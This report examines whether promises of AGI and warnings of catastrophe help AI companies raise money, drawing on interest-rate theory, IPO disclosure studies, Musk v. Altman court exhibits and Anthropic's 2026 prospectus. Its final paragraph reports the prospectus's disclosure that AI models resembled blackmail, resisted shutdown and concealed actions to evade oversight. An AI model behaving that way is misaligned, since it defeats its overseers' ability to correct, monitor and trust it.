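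Chow and colleagues first published their argument in January 2023, when real interest rates on 30- to 50-year borrowing were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within that time or markets were badly wrong. By March 2026, the 30-year real rate was 2.75 per cent. Halperin said this was the highest in 20 or 25 years, but far below what it would be if markets expected 30 per cent growth.

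If they are right, a company that convinced the whole world that AGI was near would make its own future profits less valuable today. A dollar of profit ten years away is worth 82 cents now at a real interest rate of 2 per cent, but only 7 cents at 31 per cent. Chow and colleagues therefore think that safe transformative AI could raise or lower share prices, depending on whether profits grow enough to make up for the higher rate, while deadly AI would lower them. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, the 2026 version of the paper likewise finds a large effect on interest rates and an ambiguous one on the equity premium, the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe assets.

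### Objections to the interest-rate argument

The growth half of the argument depends on people expecting to become richer themselves, but many might expect AI to take their jobs and so save more as a precaution. Chow and colleagues allow for this with an extra term in their equation, which lowers the interest rate as future consumption becomes more uncertain. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has a model in which growth jumps from 2 to 11 per cent while the risk-free interest rate falls to nearly zero; the abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Andrews and Farboodi explain that this can happen because the gains go mostly to people who own risky assets such as shares, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may become poorer.

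Another objection, in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that economic growth "is not really one thing" and might bring new goods that make money more useful in the future. If AI made it possible to buy an extra fifty years of life, for example, even very rich people would have a reason to save. A commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* thinks that extra money has still mattered less as people got richer, though new goods have weakened this tendency. The objection doesn't apply to the half of the argument in which AI kills everyone, since nobody would be alive to buy the new goods.

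_Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?_ (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) reports that central bankers also disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, expects AI to push real rates up through more investment and less saving. Its chair, Kevin Warsh, thinks AI will hold down costs and inflation, which would allow lower rates. Bond prices have so far provided little evidence for the original argument, since Andrews and Farboodi found that yields on US government bonds fell around the release of new models.

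The extinction half of the argument has its own weakness, because it is hard to profit from correctly predicting extinction. An investor can bet that interest rates will rise, but the bet pays off only if enough other people become frightened while there is still time to spend the winnings. According to an objection published alongside Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, no analyst gets paid to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1 per cent or 10 per cent. Bond markets may therefore be much worse at pricing extinction than at pricing next year's inflation.

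Even if the argument holds despite all this, interest rates can't show whether danger adds anything to the promise of AGI, because both should raise rates. Low rates also wouldn't prove that warnings have failed to raise money for AI companies, because a private funding round needs only a few convinced buyers, while a very large number of savers would have to change their minds to move the world's interest rates.

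## What research on other companies shows about bold promises and disclosed risks

Researchers have measured how investors respond to bold promises and to lists of risks, mostly at companies outside frontier AI. None of the studies below tested a warning that a company's own product might cause a catastrophe, so they apply here only by analogy. The promises in them resemble claims about near AGI and AI capabilities. The risks are mostly routine ones, such as lawsuits or the loss of a big customer, that companies list for legal reasons.

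### Disruptive visions

The closest thing to a claim of near AGI in this research is a "disruptive vision", a start-up's stated aim to upend a whole market. In *Do Disruptive Visions Pay Off?*, van Balen, Tarakci and Sood studied 918 Israeli start-ups founded between 2013 and 2016 to find out whether such visions attract money. Each start-up had posted a statement on a website where investors look for companies. Two assistants scored the statements on whether they promised drastic change, contrasted the future with a flawed present, and described a completely different way of doing an existing job. The researchers then compared the scores with the results of each company's first funding round, allowing for differences such as age, industry and founders' experience.

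Start-ups with more disruptive statements were more likely to get funding, but those that did received less money. A disruptiveness score one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical gap between a company and the average) went with 22 per cent higher odds of funding and a 24 per cent smaller sum. Only 14.8 per cent of the start-ups received any investment, and 22 per cent higher odds would raise that to about 17.5 per cent. A 24 per cent smaller sum means $87,000 less in a typical seed round, the earliest kind, and $361,000 less in a typical Series A, the round that usually follows. Taken at face value, the two effects together leave a start-up with about 10 per cent less money on average.

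Van Balen and his co-authors explain this by treating a first investment as an option. A small investment gives an investor a stake now and the chance to add more later, when it is clearer whether the business works. A promise of disruption makes investors hope for an extraordinary return, so they invest, but it also makes the outcome look more uncertain, so they invest only a little at first.

An online experiment supported this account. The researchers showed 203 people with some investing experience a profile of a fictitious company, and at random gave some of them a version in which the company promised to disrupt its industry. That version raised the odds of investing by 110 per cent, largely by raising hopes of outcomes such as a tenfold return. Participants also said how much they would pay, up to $100,000, for 20 per cent of the company. Those who read the disruptive version offered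 about 22 per cent less, after allowing for whether they had agreed to invest. Since the stake was fixed, a lower offer meant a lower valuation, whereas in the Israeli data a smaller cheque might only mean that the investor bought a smaller share.

Both parts have limitations. The result for the odds of funding in Israel is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). The raw correlation between disruptive statements and the amount raised was not significant, and the negative effect became clear only after the researchers corrected for unfunded companies having no amount to measure. In the experiment, nobody spent real money, and only 27 per cent of participants had ever backed a new business.

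The bigger problem with applying this study to OpenAI is the size of the investments. The funded start-ups raised an average of about $900,000 in a first round, often before they had a product on sale. Investors who put billions into a company with a large existing business can't treat that money as a small initial investment to learn more about the company. The findings may therefore apply more to OpenAI's earliest backers than to its recent ones. Still, the experiment's design would work well for testing whether fear attracts investment. A researcher could keep the ProSearch profile, replace the promise of disruption with a warning that the product might escape human control, and see how much people offered for the same 20 per cent stake.

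### Dotcom names and blockchain plans

Researchers can use an event study to measure how a piece of news affected the share price of a publicly traded company. They estimate how much the price would have changed without the news, usually from how the rest of the market moved, and subtract that from the actual change. The difference is called the abnormal return. If a share rises 10 per cent on a day when researchers would have expected a 2 per cent rise based on the market, the abnormal return is 8 per cent.

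*A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) studied companies that announced they were changing to internet-style "dotcom" names. Their shares earned abnormal returns of about 74 per cent over the ten days around the announcement. The gain was similar whether or not the company did much business on the internet, and the researchers found no sign that it faded afterwards.

That is striking evidence that a word can move a share price during a boom. I am less convinced by the paper's conclusion that the gain was permanent.

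Internet shares collapsed from March 2000, so whether researchers find a reversal depends on how long they track share prices. Companies may also change their names when they have other good news to announce.

The blockchain boom of 2017 produced a similar jump, but the gains mostly disappeared. Four researchers at Tulane University studied 82 companies that had mentioned blockchain, bitcoin or cryptocurrency in the reports US companies file with the SEC after important events. They called a company "speculative" if its first such filing showed no real commitment to the technology or track record in it, only something like a vague future plan. In their summary of the study, *Riding the Mania of Blockchain* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019), they report that shares in the speculative companies rose strongly at first and lost most of the gain within 30 days. Shares in companies with real blockchain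 business hardly moved, possibly because investors already knew about it.

A larger study, *I am a blockchain too*, covers 713 announcements around the world and finds an average abnormal return of about 5 per cent on the day. Smaller companies gained more, and so did companies whose announcements were speculative. In both studies, share prices reacted more strongly when bitcoin was doing well. If talk of AGI works in the same way, it should have helped companies more when investors were eagerly buying AI shares than in the autumn of 2026, when they were selling them.

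Frontier AI companies look more like the companies with real blockchain business than the speculative ones, because they train the models themselves and investors know it. The blockchain results therefore suggest that adding fashionable words to a filing would do little for Anthropic, though it might do a good deal for a small company in another industry that suddenly announced an AI strategy. A higher share price brings a listed company no cash unless it sells new shares before the price falls again, and most of the speculative blockchain companies had about a month to do that.

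### AI washing

"AI washing", the AI version of the blockchain trick, means exaggerating or inventing a company's use of AI to attract investors or customers. The term is modeled on "greenwashing", the same practice with environmental claims.

In March 2024 the SEC announced that two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, had agreed to pay a total of $400,000 to settle charges against them. The SEC found that Delphia had advertised an AI system that used clients' data to choose investments, but that Delphia did not have this capability. In April 2025 the SEC accused Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, of raising more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases. The SEC alleged that contract workers completed them by hand.

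If the allegation is right, Nate raised money with a false but ordinary claim about what its shopping app could do, which shows that a boast can attract investors without a warning of catastrophe. We can't tell from this case how much less Saniger would have raised by telling the truth.

A case about Nate is also much easier to bring than one about a vague forecast of AGI, because investigators can find out whether software or people completed the purchases.

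### How a list of risks affects an offering

Research on risk disclosure mostly concerns IPOs, and its usual measure is easy to misread. The first-day return is:

first-day return = (first closing price − offer price) ÷ offer price

Anthropic's shares rose from $83 to $97.17, a first-day return of about 17 per cent. Investors who bought at $83 gained, but the company could probably have charged more, which is why economists call the gap "underpricing". A study that links some kind of language to higher first-day returns therefore doesn't show that the language raised more money, and may well show that it raised less.

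*Strategic Disclosure and the Pricing of Initial Public Offerings* (Hanley and Hoberg, 2007) measured the share of the prospectus given to risk factors by 2,044 companies that went public in the United States between 1996 and 2005. The average was 18 per cent. Companies with a larger share had higher first-day returns and did worse over the following year. When bankers raised the offer price during the roadshow, they raised it by more for these companies.

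The price went up twice for the companies that listed the most risks. Hanley and Hoberg attribute this to bankers pricing risky companies cautiously to begin with. Long risk sections tended to come from young companies with small offerings and less prestigious banks, and such companies have plenty of risks to list. The study can't separate the effect of the list from the effect of being that sort of company, so it doesn't prove that disclosing risks attracts investors.

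Arnold, Fishe and North had earlier found the same combination of high first-day returns and poor later ones, and attributed the later losses to some of the listed risks coming true. Hanley and Hoberg suggest that investors may instead have underestimated the risks when they bought. If so, investors paid too much despite the warnings in the prospectus, and a warning in an S-1 would do the company little harm, at least when it raises the money.

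Companies have good reason to publish long lists of risks whatever investors think of them, because shareholders can sue over an omission if the shares fall below the offer price. Hanley and Hoberg (2011), in *Litigation Risk, Strategic Disclosure and the Underpricing of Initial Public Offerings*, found that strong disclosure protected companies against every kind of lawsuit the study covered. Their 2007 paper also found that companies revised the prospectus substantially after learning bad news during the roadshow, but not after learning good news. An alarming sentence in a prospectus is therefore poor evidence of a sales strategy, because a cautious lawyer would also want it there.

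### Specific and vague language

The length of a document is a crude measure because companies copy much of the text from one another. Hanley and Hoberg (2010) separated the copied text from the rest in *The Information Content of IPO Prospectuses*. They counted the words in 1,750 prospectuses and estimated how much of each company's choice of words could be explained by recent IPOs and by earlier ones in the same industry. They called the explained part "standard" and the remainder "informative".

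Prospectuses with one standard deviation more informative content had about 8 per cent less underpricing, while those with one standard deviation more standard content had first-day returns about 4 per cent higher. The link was strongest in the section where managers discuss the company's finances and prospects. Legal language made little difference, and marketing language was associated with less accurate pricing. Hanley and Hoberg think the informative prospectuses reflect more research before the offering, so bankers have less need to reward investors for helping them find the right price. On that reading, most of the benefit comes from the research, and a company couldn't get the same benefit by hiring a better writer.

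Other studies found similar patterns. Park and Patel found less underpricing when the prospectus was less ambiguous (*How Does Ambiguity Influence IPO Underpricing?*, 2015). *Uncertainty and IPO initial returns* covers 1,320 prospectuses in China from 2007 to 2016 and links a negative or uncertain tone to lower long-term returns.

Badawi and Baker (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on how companies word their risks. In *Fact, Opinion, and the Function of Securities Law*, they trained a language model to sort sentences into facts, which can be checked, and opinions, which describe a state of mind. They counted most sentences with "may" or "could" as opinions because courts generally consider such statements too speculative to support a lawsuit. They then applied the model to 17,276 annual reports from 2007 to 2021.

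When a company made its risk factors more factual than the year before, its shares did slightly better. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with an abnormal return of about 0.37 percentage points, measured from the day before the report to 20 trading days after it, and with a chance of a shareholder lawsuit within two years that was about half a percentage point higher. Badawi and Baker link the two results, arguing that investors trust a statement more when the company could be sued for getting it wrong. Lengthening the section was associated with an abnormal return of about −0.22 percentage points over the same period. Even so, the average risk section grew from about 4,500 words in 2007 to about 16,100 in 2021, while the factual share fell from 56 to 48 per cent.

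These effects are small. Companies also choose their own wording, so something else about the business may explain part of them. The pattern also appeared across 2,229 IPOs, where companies whose risk sections were more factual tended to have smaller first-day jumps in share price.

Opinions in a prospectus also carry legal risk. In *Omnicare*, a 2015 case that Badawi and Baker describe, the US Supreme Court held that investors can sue over an opinion if the company did not really hold it or left out important facts about its basis. An executive who privately doubts that AGI is two years away risks little by predicting it at a conference, but would take a considerably greater legal risk by putting the same forecast in an S-1.

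A warning that AI could one day kill everyone is bad risk disclosure by the standards of this research, because it is vague, nobody can check it, and it makes the document longer. If investors treat it like any other risk factor, it should lower the share price a little. But the warning also suggests that the product is powerful, unlike an ordinary risk factor such as the possible loss of a large customer.

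## What frontier AI companies told private investors

OpenAI and Anthropic raised their early money in private, so the record of what they told investors is incomplete. Much of it comes from Musk's lawsuit against Altman, OpenAI and Microsoft, in which he accused them of turning a charity he had funded into a business. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026 and made years of emails, slide decks and board memos public. The rest comes from leaks, the companies' own websites and investors who have explained their decisions.

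### OpenAI's founding emails

The earliest exhibits listed in Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* date from 2015. That June, Altman proposed to Musk a laboratory that would "create the first general AI" and treat safety as "a first-class requirement". He later suggested that Musk commit $100 million. He also promised that researchers would need the board's consent to release any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity". Musk replied to one of these messages that he would give the project whatever time was useful, even at the expense of SpaceX and Tesla. He wrote that if he really believed AI was "potentially the biggest near-term existential threat", he should act on it.

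This exchange is the closest the record comes to a catastrophe warning that brought in money. Musk donated about $38 million to OpenAI, according to Courthouse News' *Musk testimony continues in OpenAI fight*. He wanted a say in who built AGI. He can't have been paying for a valuable stake in a dangerous technology, because he got no shares. Altman didn't have to frighten him, since Musk had already invested in DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and said that year that he had done so to keep an eye on AI and not to earn a return. The exchange fits Gebru and Torres's account, in which funders were already believers, better than it fits Ng's.

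Donations on this scale could not fund frontier research for long. Musk's money manager withheld the usual quarterly $5 million in August 2017. By December 2018, according to a timeline that OpenAI published during the dispute, Musk was telling the company to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it".

### Microsoft hears about AGI and says no

Microsoft was first interested in OpenAI for publicity and cloud customers. In an August 2016 slide deck, its staff predicted that working with OpenAI would give a "halo effect" to Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. GeekWire, a technology news site, found the deck among more than 200 court documents. Microsoft agreed to supply OpenAI with $50 million of computing over three years.

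A year later, Altman asked Microsoft for far more so that OpenAI could train software to beat the best human players at the video game Dota 2. He told Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that it would be "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI", which was a claim about capability. Microsoft's cloud executives worked out what it would cost them and refused.

The executives discussed OpenAI again around the start of 2018, this time after hearing a claim that AGI was near. In an email quoted by TechCentral.ie, Nadella wrote that Musk was telling everyone OpenAI was on the verge of big AGI breakthroughs, but that he himself couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it would help Microsoft. Harry Shum, who ran Microsoft's AI research, had visited the laboratory a year earlier and could see no "immediate breakthrough in AGI". Eric Horvitz, the chief scientist, suspected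 that OpenAI had chosen the Dota project to show "how AI can crush humans", because Musk wanted people to worry about AI.

Microsoft, a very rich potential backer, had heard that AGI was close and believed it was watching a demonstration of danger, but it didn't agree to a bigger deal. This is only one refusal, and OpenAI was still a non-profit with no shares to sell. But Microsoft's own experts checked the claim about AGI and weren't impressed, which counts against the idea that such talk is enough to persuade investors.

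### "In the spirit of a donation"

In March 2019, OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money while the non-profit stayed in control. OpenAI (2019) said in a public post that first-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and the non-profit would keep anything above that. The company would concentrate on research for the time being and hoped to work out how to make a return "only once we've created safe AGI".

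With returns capped at a hundred times the investment, an investor who gave OpenAI a 2 per cent chance of reaching the cap, and assumed it would otherwise return nothing, could expect on average to double their money. An investor in 2019 therefore didn't need to think AGI likely, only somewhat more likely than most people did. A claim that raised the investor's estimate from 0.5 to 2 per cent would have turned an expected loss of half the investment into an expected doubling.

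The post is mostly about AGI but gives no date for it. One paragraph lists dangers, including machines pursuing badly specified goals, malicious people subverting AI systems, and an economy that grows out of control without improving people's lives. It does not say that large numbers of people could die. The post also includes a promise that OpenAI would merge with a like-minded rival to avoid a race, even if investors got nothing, which no ordinary investor would welcome.

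OpenAI's paperwork for investors began with a warning in a purple box. One version, which Heise's *Investments are donations* found on OpenAI's website in 2024, advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", because nobody could be sure what role money would play once AGI existed. The summary of terms that Altman sent Musk before the company's launch already included the line about donations.

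Most of this notice is an ordinary disclaimer that investors could lose everything and that OpenAI might never make a profit and had no duty to try. The line about money after AGI is stranger, because it means investors might get nothing useful back even if OpenAI succeeded completely. This risk factor is also a boast about the technology, and it would appeal to someone who already took AGI seriously. It didn't appeal to Jared Birchall, Musk's money manager, who testified that he thought "a for-profit asking for donations wasn't realistic". A later agreement for a related holding company, Aestas, LLC (2023), has a similar box on its front page, which includes the part about never making a profit but not the lines about donations and money after AGI.

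Altman went further at a venture capital event in May 2019, where he said that OpenAI had no revenue and no idea how it would get any. He said it had made investors a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system to find a way to earn them a return. The audience laughed. He also said that a successful OpenAI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". Zvi brings up the second remark in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* because OpenAI later moved to remove the caps on investors' returns.

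Altman offered no product, customers or business plan, only the prospect of an AI intelligent enough to supply them. He gave no date and, in these remarks, no warning of catastrophe. Investments made on this basis would be good evidence that the promise of AGI can raise money, but not that fear can.

### Why Khosla and Microsoft paid

Vinod Khosla, OpenAI's first venture capital investor, put in $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion, twice his largest previous initial investment in a company. He also sent his firm's investors the only apology letter in its history, admitting that the deal looked "foolhardy" and that he was "doing it anyway". Khosla told this story to Fortune, which reports that he invested because Google and the Chinese company Baidu were racing ahead and he did not want Chinese AI to dominate the West (Lazarus, 2026, *OpenAI's original VC bet*).

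Khosla was recalling a successful investment seven years later, so he may have remembered his reasons as better than they were. But he has never sounded like someone who invested because of the danger. After OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, Khosla complained of "misplaced concern about existential risk" in *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*.

Microsoft's reasons matter more because it supplied most of the money. After its first investment, of $1 billion in July 2019, it accounted for 85 per cent of the partnership's capital, and at one point for 98 per cent. In the joint press release, Altman called the creation of AGI "the most important technological development in human history", but in private Microsoft's executives wrote mostly about Google.

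*Thoughts on OpenAI* (Internal Tech Emails, 2024) reprints part of an email that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, sent to Nadella and Bill Gates that June. Scott had been "highly dismissive" while the leading laboratories competed at games. They then used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft couldn't easily copy, and he became "very, very worried" when he looked into how far Microsoft was behind Google. In the court's copy of the exchange, included in *Thoughts on OpenAI*, Nadella replied that the email "explains, why I want us to do this" (Nadella and Scott, 2019).

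Scott and the finance chief, Amy Hood, then asked Microsoft's board for the money. According to GeekWire, they argued in a memo that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" Google's results and that building its own programme without OpenAI would be slow and risky. They also argued that Azure needed a customer demanding enough to show what Microsoft should build. Hood expected to earn more from selling computing to OpenAI than from the investment itself. She said that OpenAI's cap on profits was larger than "90% of public companies", and was therefore neither constraining nor altruistic.

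Fear of a competitor was certainly a motive in Scott's 2019 case for investing, but nothing in the published parts of that case depends on AI being dangerous. Scott is a particularly useful witness because he signed the extinction statement in 2023, so he was evidently willing to take the danger seriously.

Later rounds were more commercial still. In 2021, Altman told Microsoft that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". In 2022, according to testimony by Mira Murati, then a senior OpenAI executive, he told staff that they had to reach $100 million in revenue to justify Microsoft's next investment, which could be as large as $10 billion. That April, Nadella wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, as GeekWire reported from the trial. (IBM gave Microsoft the contract for its PC software in 1980 and watched its supplier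 become the bigger company.)

Negotiations over the $10 billion began in the summer of 2022, months before Altman's "lights-out for all of us" remark, so the remark cannot have prompted them. A memo to Microsoft's board in January 2023 projected a return of $92 billion on a cumulative investment of $13 billion. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes this return as Microsoft's goal. Nadella testified that the return could just as easily have been zero.

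### Anthropic's believers and its 2023 pitch

Anthropic's first investors are better evidence that concern about danger can bring in money. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's $124 million round in 2021, and the other backers included Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Tallinn had co-founded two organisations that study or campaign on existential risk, and Moskovitz was among the largest donors to work on AI safety. Bankman-Fried's FTX led the next round, of $580 million, in 2022. Anthropic had almost no revenue at that stage, so existing sales can't explain the investment.

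These investors probably put in money partly because they thought AI was dangerous and wanted careful people to build it. In Ng's mechanism, by contrast, investors take the danger as a sign that the product will be lucrative. Funding motivated by safety also depends on a few rich people with unusual views. The two rounds together raised $704 million, a large sum for a start-up but only about 5 per cent of the $13 billion that Anthropic raised in a single round in September 2025, according to Sacra.

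The pitch for the 2022 round might show how much Anthropic emphasized the danger to investors. Dominguez (2026), who writes a newsletter for start-up founders, claims to have its ten slides and calls them a "safety-first pitch". His account is weak evidence, though. He dates the deck to late 2022, but the round closed that spring. He also lists $1 billion as already raised, but Anthropic had raised $124 million before that round.

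TechCrunch obtained a better-documented deck from early 2023, and AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023) summarises TechCrunch's findings. Anthropic wanted up to $5 billion over two years to compete with OpenAI and enter more than a dozen industries. It planned to spend $1 billion on a model called "Claude-Next", ten times as capable as any then available. In the most quoted passage, Anthropic predicted that such models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy" and that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

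This is a near-AGI claim with a date, and it is well suited to raising money. A powerful technology might enrich its customers while competition holds down its makers' profits. But if no one can ever catch the leaders, they keep the profits, which raises the value of success (V₁ in the earlier formula), and an investor who waits until 2027 will be too late. Anthropic presented this prospect to investors as an opportunity, while people who worry about existential risk tend to find it alarming because it would leave a few companies with enormous power.

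In the reported passages, Anthropic presented safety as a product feature and did not warn of catastrophe. Its training method was supposed to make Claude less harmful and easier to steer than ChatGPT. A company choosing a chatbot for its customers would pay for that even if it never considered human extinction. Anthropic was then seeking $300 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion, and closed the round that May with $450 million.

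The prediction has not held up especially well. Khosla, whose investment in OpenAI would benefit from a lasting lead, told Fortune in March 2026 that the best model would probably come from a different company every six months.

By then investors were writing about Anthropic more conventionally. A report from Contrary Research, which belongs to a venture capital firm, opens its case for the company by comparing AI with the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

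### Safe Superintelligence

The critics' best case is Safe Superintelligence, a company whose name refers to the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and one of the directors who fired Altman, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. It raised $1 billion that September at a reported valuation of $5 billion, and $2 billion more in April 2025 at a reported $32 billion. It had no product or revenue and told investors not to expect any for years. In its founding statement, the company promised to do nothing but build a safe superintelligence, and to insulate the work from "short-term commercial pressures".

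Revenue and product quality can't explain why the company's valuation rose more than sixfold in seven months, to $32 billion, because it had no revenue and nobody outside had seen a product. Investors must have valued something about the story or the person telling it.

It is less clear that talk of danger brought in any of the money. The founding statement opens with the claim that "superintelligence is within reach", and it does not describe what an unsafe one might do. Without the word "safe", investors would still have had that claim from one of the most cited AI researchers alive, who had helped build the GPT models and the image-recognition system that began the deep learning boom. One of the first backers was the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen had called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity "a profound category error" in a 2023 essay,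 so his firm, at least, is unlikely to have invested out of fear.

Safety may still have helped indirectly by giving Sutskever a reason to refuse to sell anything early. In another start-up, that refusal would look like the lack of a product. Isolating the effect of safety would require a comparison with an equally celebrated scientist who asked for the same amount of money without mentioning it.

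### SoftBank's superintelligence

Masayoshi Son's company, SoftBank, led OpenAI's $40 billion round in 2025. That autumn, it sold its entire stake in the chipmaker Nvidia for $5.8 billion, partly to pay for such investments. As the head of a listed company, Son also has to persuade his own shareholders and lenders to support his plans. In June 2024, he told them that AI 10,000 times as clever as a human would arrive within ten years, and that he had been born to bring it about.

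His 2026 message to shareholders is similar, and in it he assures them that AI will not replace people. He talks about superintelligence far more extravagantly than Altman or Amodei usually do, but says little about its dangers in his pitch.

Son's case is strong evidence that belief in superintelligence can lead an investor to put in tens of billions of dollars, but weaker evidence that an AI company's statements produced the belief. He was already predicting in 2017, when OpenAI was a small non-profit, that computer chips would have an IQ of 10,000 within thirty years.

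### The Microsoft AGI clause

Fortune (2024) explained that under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, OpenAI's non-profit board would decide when the company had "attained AGI", and Microsoft's licence would not cover AGI or anything after it. An investor who believed that AGI was three years away should have paid less for such a contract, because the licence would stop covering OpenAI's new technology just as that technology became most valuable.

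Microsoft signed anyway, which suggests that it was paying mainly for what OpenAI would build before AGI. Nadella said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". According to The Information, the two companies also agreed in 2023 to define AGI as a system capable of generating about $100 billion in profit for OpenAI's early investors. Under that definition, OpenAI could not announce AGI and leave the deal before Microsoft had a good prospect of its return.

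In October 2025, Microsoft negotiated access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, "including models that achieve AGI", as Slashdot's *The Microsoft-OpenAI Files* put it. The new terms required an independent panel to confirm any declaration that AGI had arrived. The companies removed the AGI clause in April 2026, as the Musk trial began. Microsoft kept its licence until 2032 but lost exclusivity.

These changes could mean that Microsoft had come to believe in AGI, but they could equally mean that it feared OpenAI's board would declare AGI for tactical reasons. Such a declaration would be a problem even for a company that thought AGI was nonsense.

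### How often danger appears

The table covers seven documents or sets of messages that went to private funders or to the Microsoft board that approved the funding. "None reported" means the published parts contain no such statement.

| Document | Danger | AGI | Business case | Money that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's founding emails, 2015 | Central | Yes, undated | Very little | About $38 million in donations from Musk |
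| Altman's Dota 2 pitch to Microsoft, 2017 | None reported | None reported | Publicity for Azure | None |
| OpenAI's capped-profit terms, 2019 | One paragraph | Throughout, undated | Capped return, no product plans | $50 million from Khosla, among others |
| Microsoft board memo, June 2019 | None reported | None reported | Google's lead, skills, cloud computing | $1 billion |
| Microsoft board memo, January 2023 | None reported | None reported | $92 billion return | $10 billion |
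| Anthropic's pitch deck, 2023 | None reported | Powerful models by 2025–26 | Automation across many industries | $450 million |
| Safe Superintelligence's founding statement, 2024 | Implied by "safe" | "Within reach" | None | About $3 billion |

Four of the seven documents mention AGI or superintelligence, and only the last two present it as close. Four make some kind of business case. Only the founding emails warn of catastrophe in the strict sense, and they raised the least money of any successful pitch. Seven documents are far too few for a percentage to mean much, but private funders seem to have heard about AGI fairly often and about catastrophe rarely.

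The court exhibits probably understate how much OpenAI and Microsoft discussed the danger of AI. GeekWire describes the filed documents as a partial record that Musk's side selected to support his claims. His lawyers wanted to show that the two companies cared about money, so they had reason to pick emails about revenue and leave out emails about extinction. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, also limited what the jury could hear on the subject, telling the lawyers that this was "not a trial about the safety risks of artificial intelligence".

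Leaks have the opposite bias, because a reporter with a confidential pitch deck will usually quote its most startling lines. A warning that the product might kill everyone would have been more startling than anything published from Anthropic's 2023 deck, so its absence from the coverage is some evidence, though not proof, that the deck contained no such warning.

Neither source records what people said in meetings. Scott testified that he learned about OpenAI's capped-profit plan in 2018 over dinner with Altman at a restaurant in Menlo Park, but no transcript exists to show whether they discussed AI catastrophe.

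## What Anthropic's 2026 share prospectus said, and how buyers responded

Anthropic said little about catastrophe in its leaked 2023 pitch to private investors. But it warned in the S-1 for its IPO, published on 26 October 2026, that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors then bought $81.3 billion of the shares. The law gives a company reason to print such a warning even if it expects the warning to put buyers off, so this may not be an example of fear selling shares.

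### Why companies list what could go wrong

Shareholders who sue a company over a material falsehood or omission in its S-1 don't have to prove that it meant to deceive them. They can also sue the directors, the officers who signed the document and the underwriters (the banks that sold the shares), but these defendants aren't liable if they show that they investigated with reasonable care. The damages can't exceed what the public paid for the shares.

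An investor who sues over a speech has a harder case to prove, because they generally have to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

Publishing risk factors protects a company. If an AI disaster destroyed the value of Anthropic's shares, a shareholder would struggle to argue that the company had hidden the danger. More generally, Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Research, said that a company going public must set out its risks "very clearly" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

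Anthropic had an extra reason to mention extinction in its prospectus, because its employees had already warned of it. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on making AI systems do what people intend, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10 per cent within the decade. If the prospectus had left extinction out, any shareholder who later sued could have cited his post. The State of AI pointed out that existential risk had for years been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss", but that the company would soon have to describe the same risk in a document signed by its officers and directors.

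Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called the end of civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor" and offered a draft of one before Anthropic published its own.

### The risks in the filing

Ortutay counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page prospectus, or 28 per cent. Risk factors averaged 18 per cent of the document in Hanley and Hoberg's study of older IPOs. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compared the risk sections of several technology companies and found 69,800 words in Anthropic's and 15,600 in Meta's.

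The second-longest risk section, at 50,400 words, was from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers. Few people expect quantum computers to cause human extinction, so a company can evidently write a long risk section without warning of catastrophe. Much of Anthropic's list is also routine. The company depends on a few large customers, might lose key staff, and has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing while its customers can cut their usage fairly quickly.

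ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the full sentence that made headlines, in which Anthropic states that "concerns have been raised", by its own people and by outsiders, that sufficiently advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks without proper safeguards. Anthropic adds that the danger would be greatest if people misused or weaponised such systems or let them act with a high degree of autonomy.

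In that sentence, Anthropic says that some people are worried, which is plainly true and would be very hard to sue over. It doesn't say there whether it shares their concerns or how likely it thinks a catastrophe is.

Anthropic also disclosed that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down. Its models have become better at getting around oversight, sometimes by concealing what they are doing. Anthropic warned that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company increasingly uses its models for safety research, so a badly behaved model could undermine the work meant to catch it. Anthropic also doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic accident.

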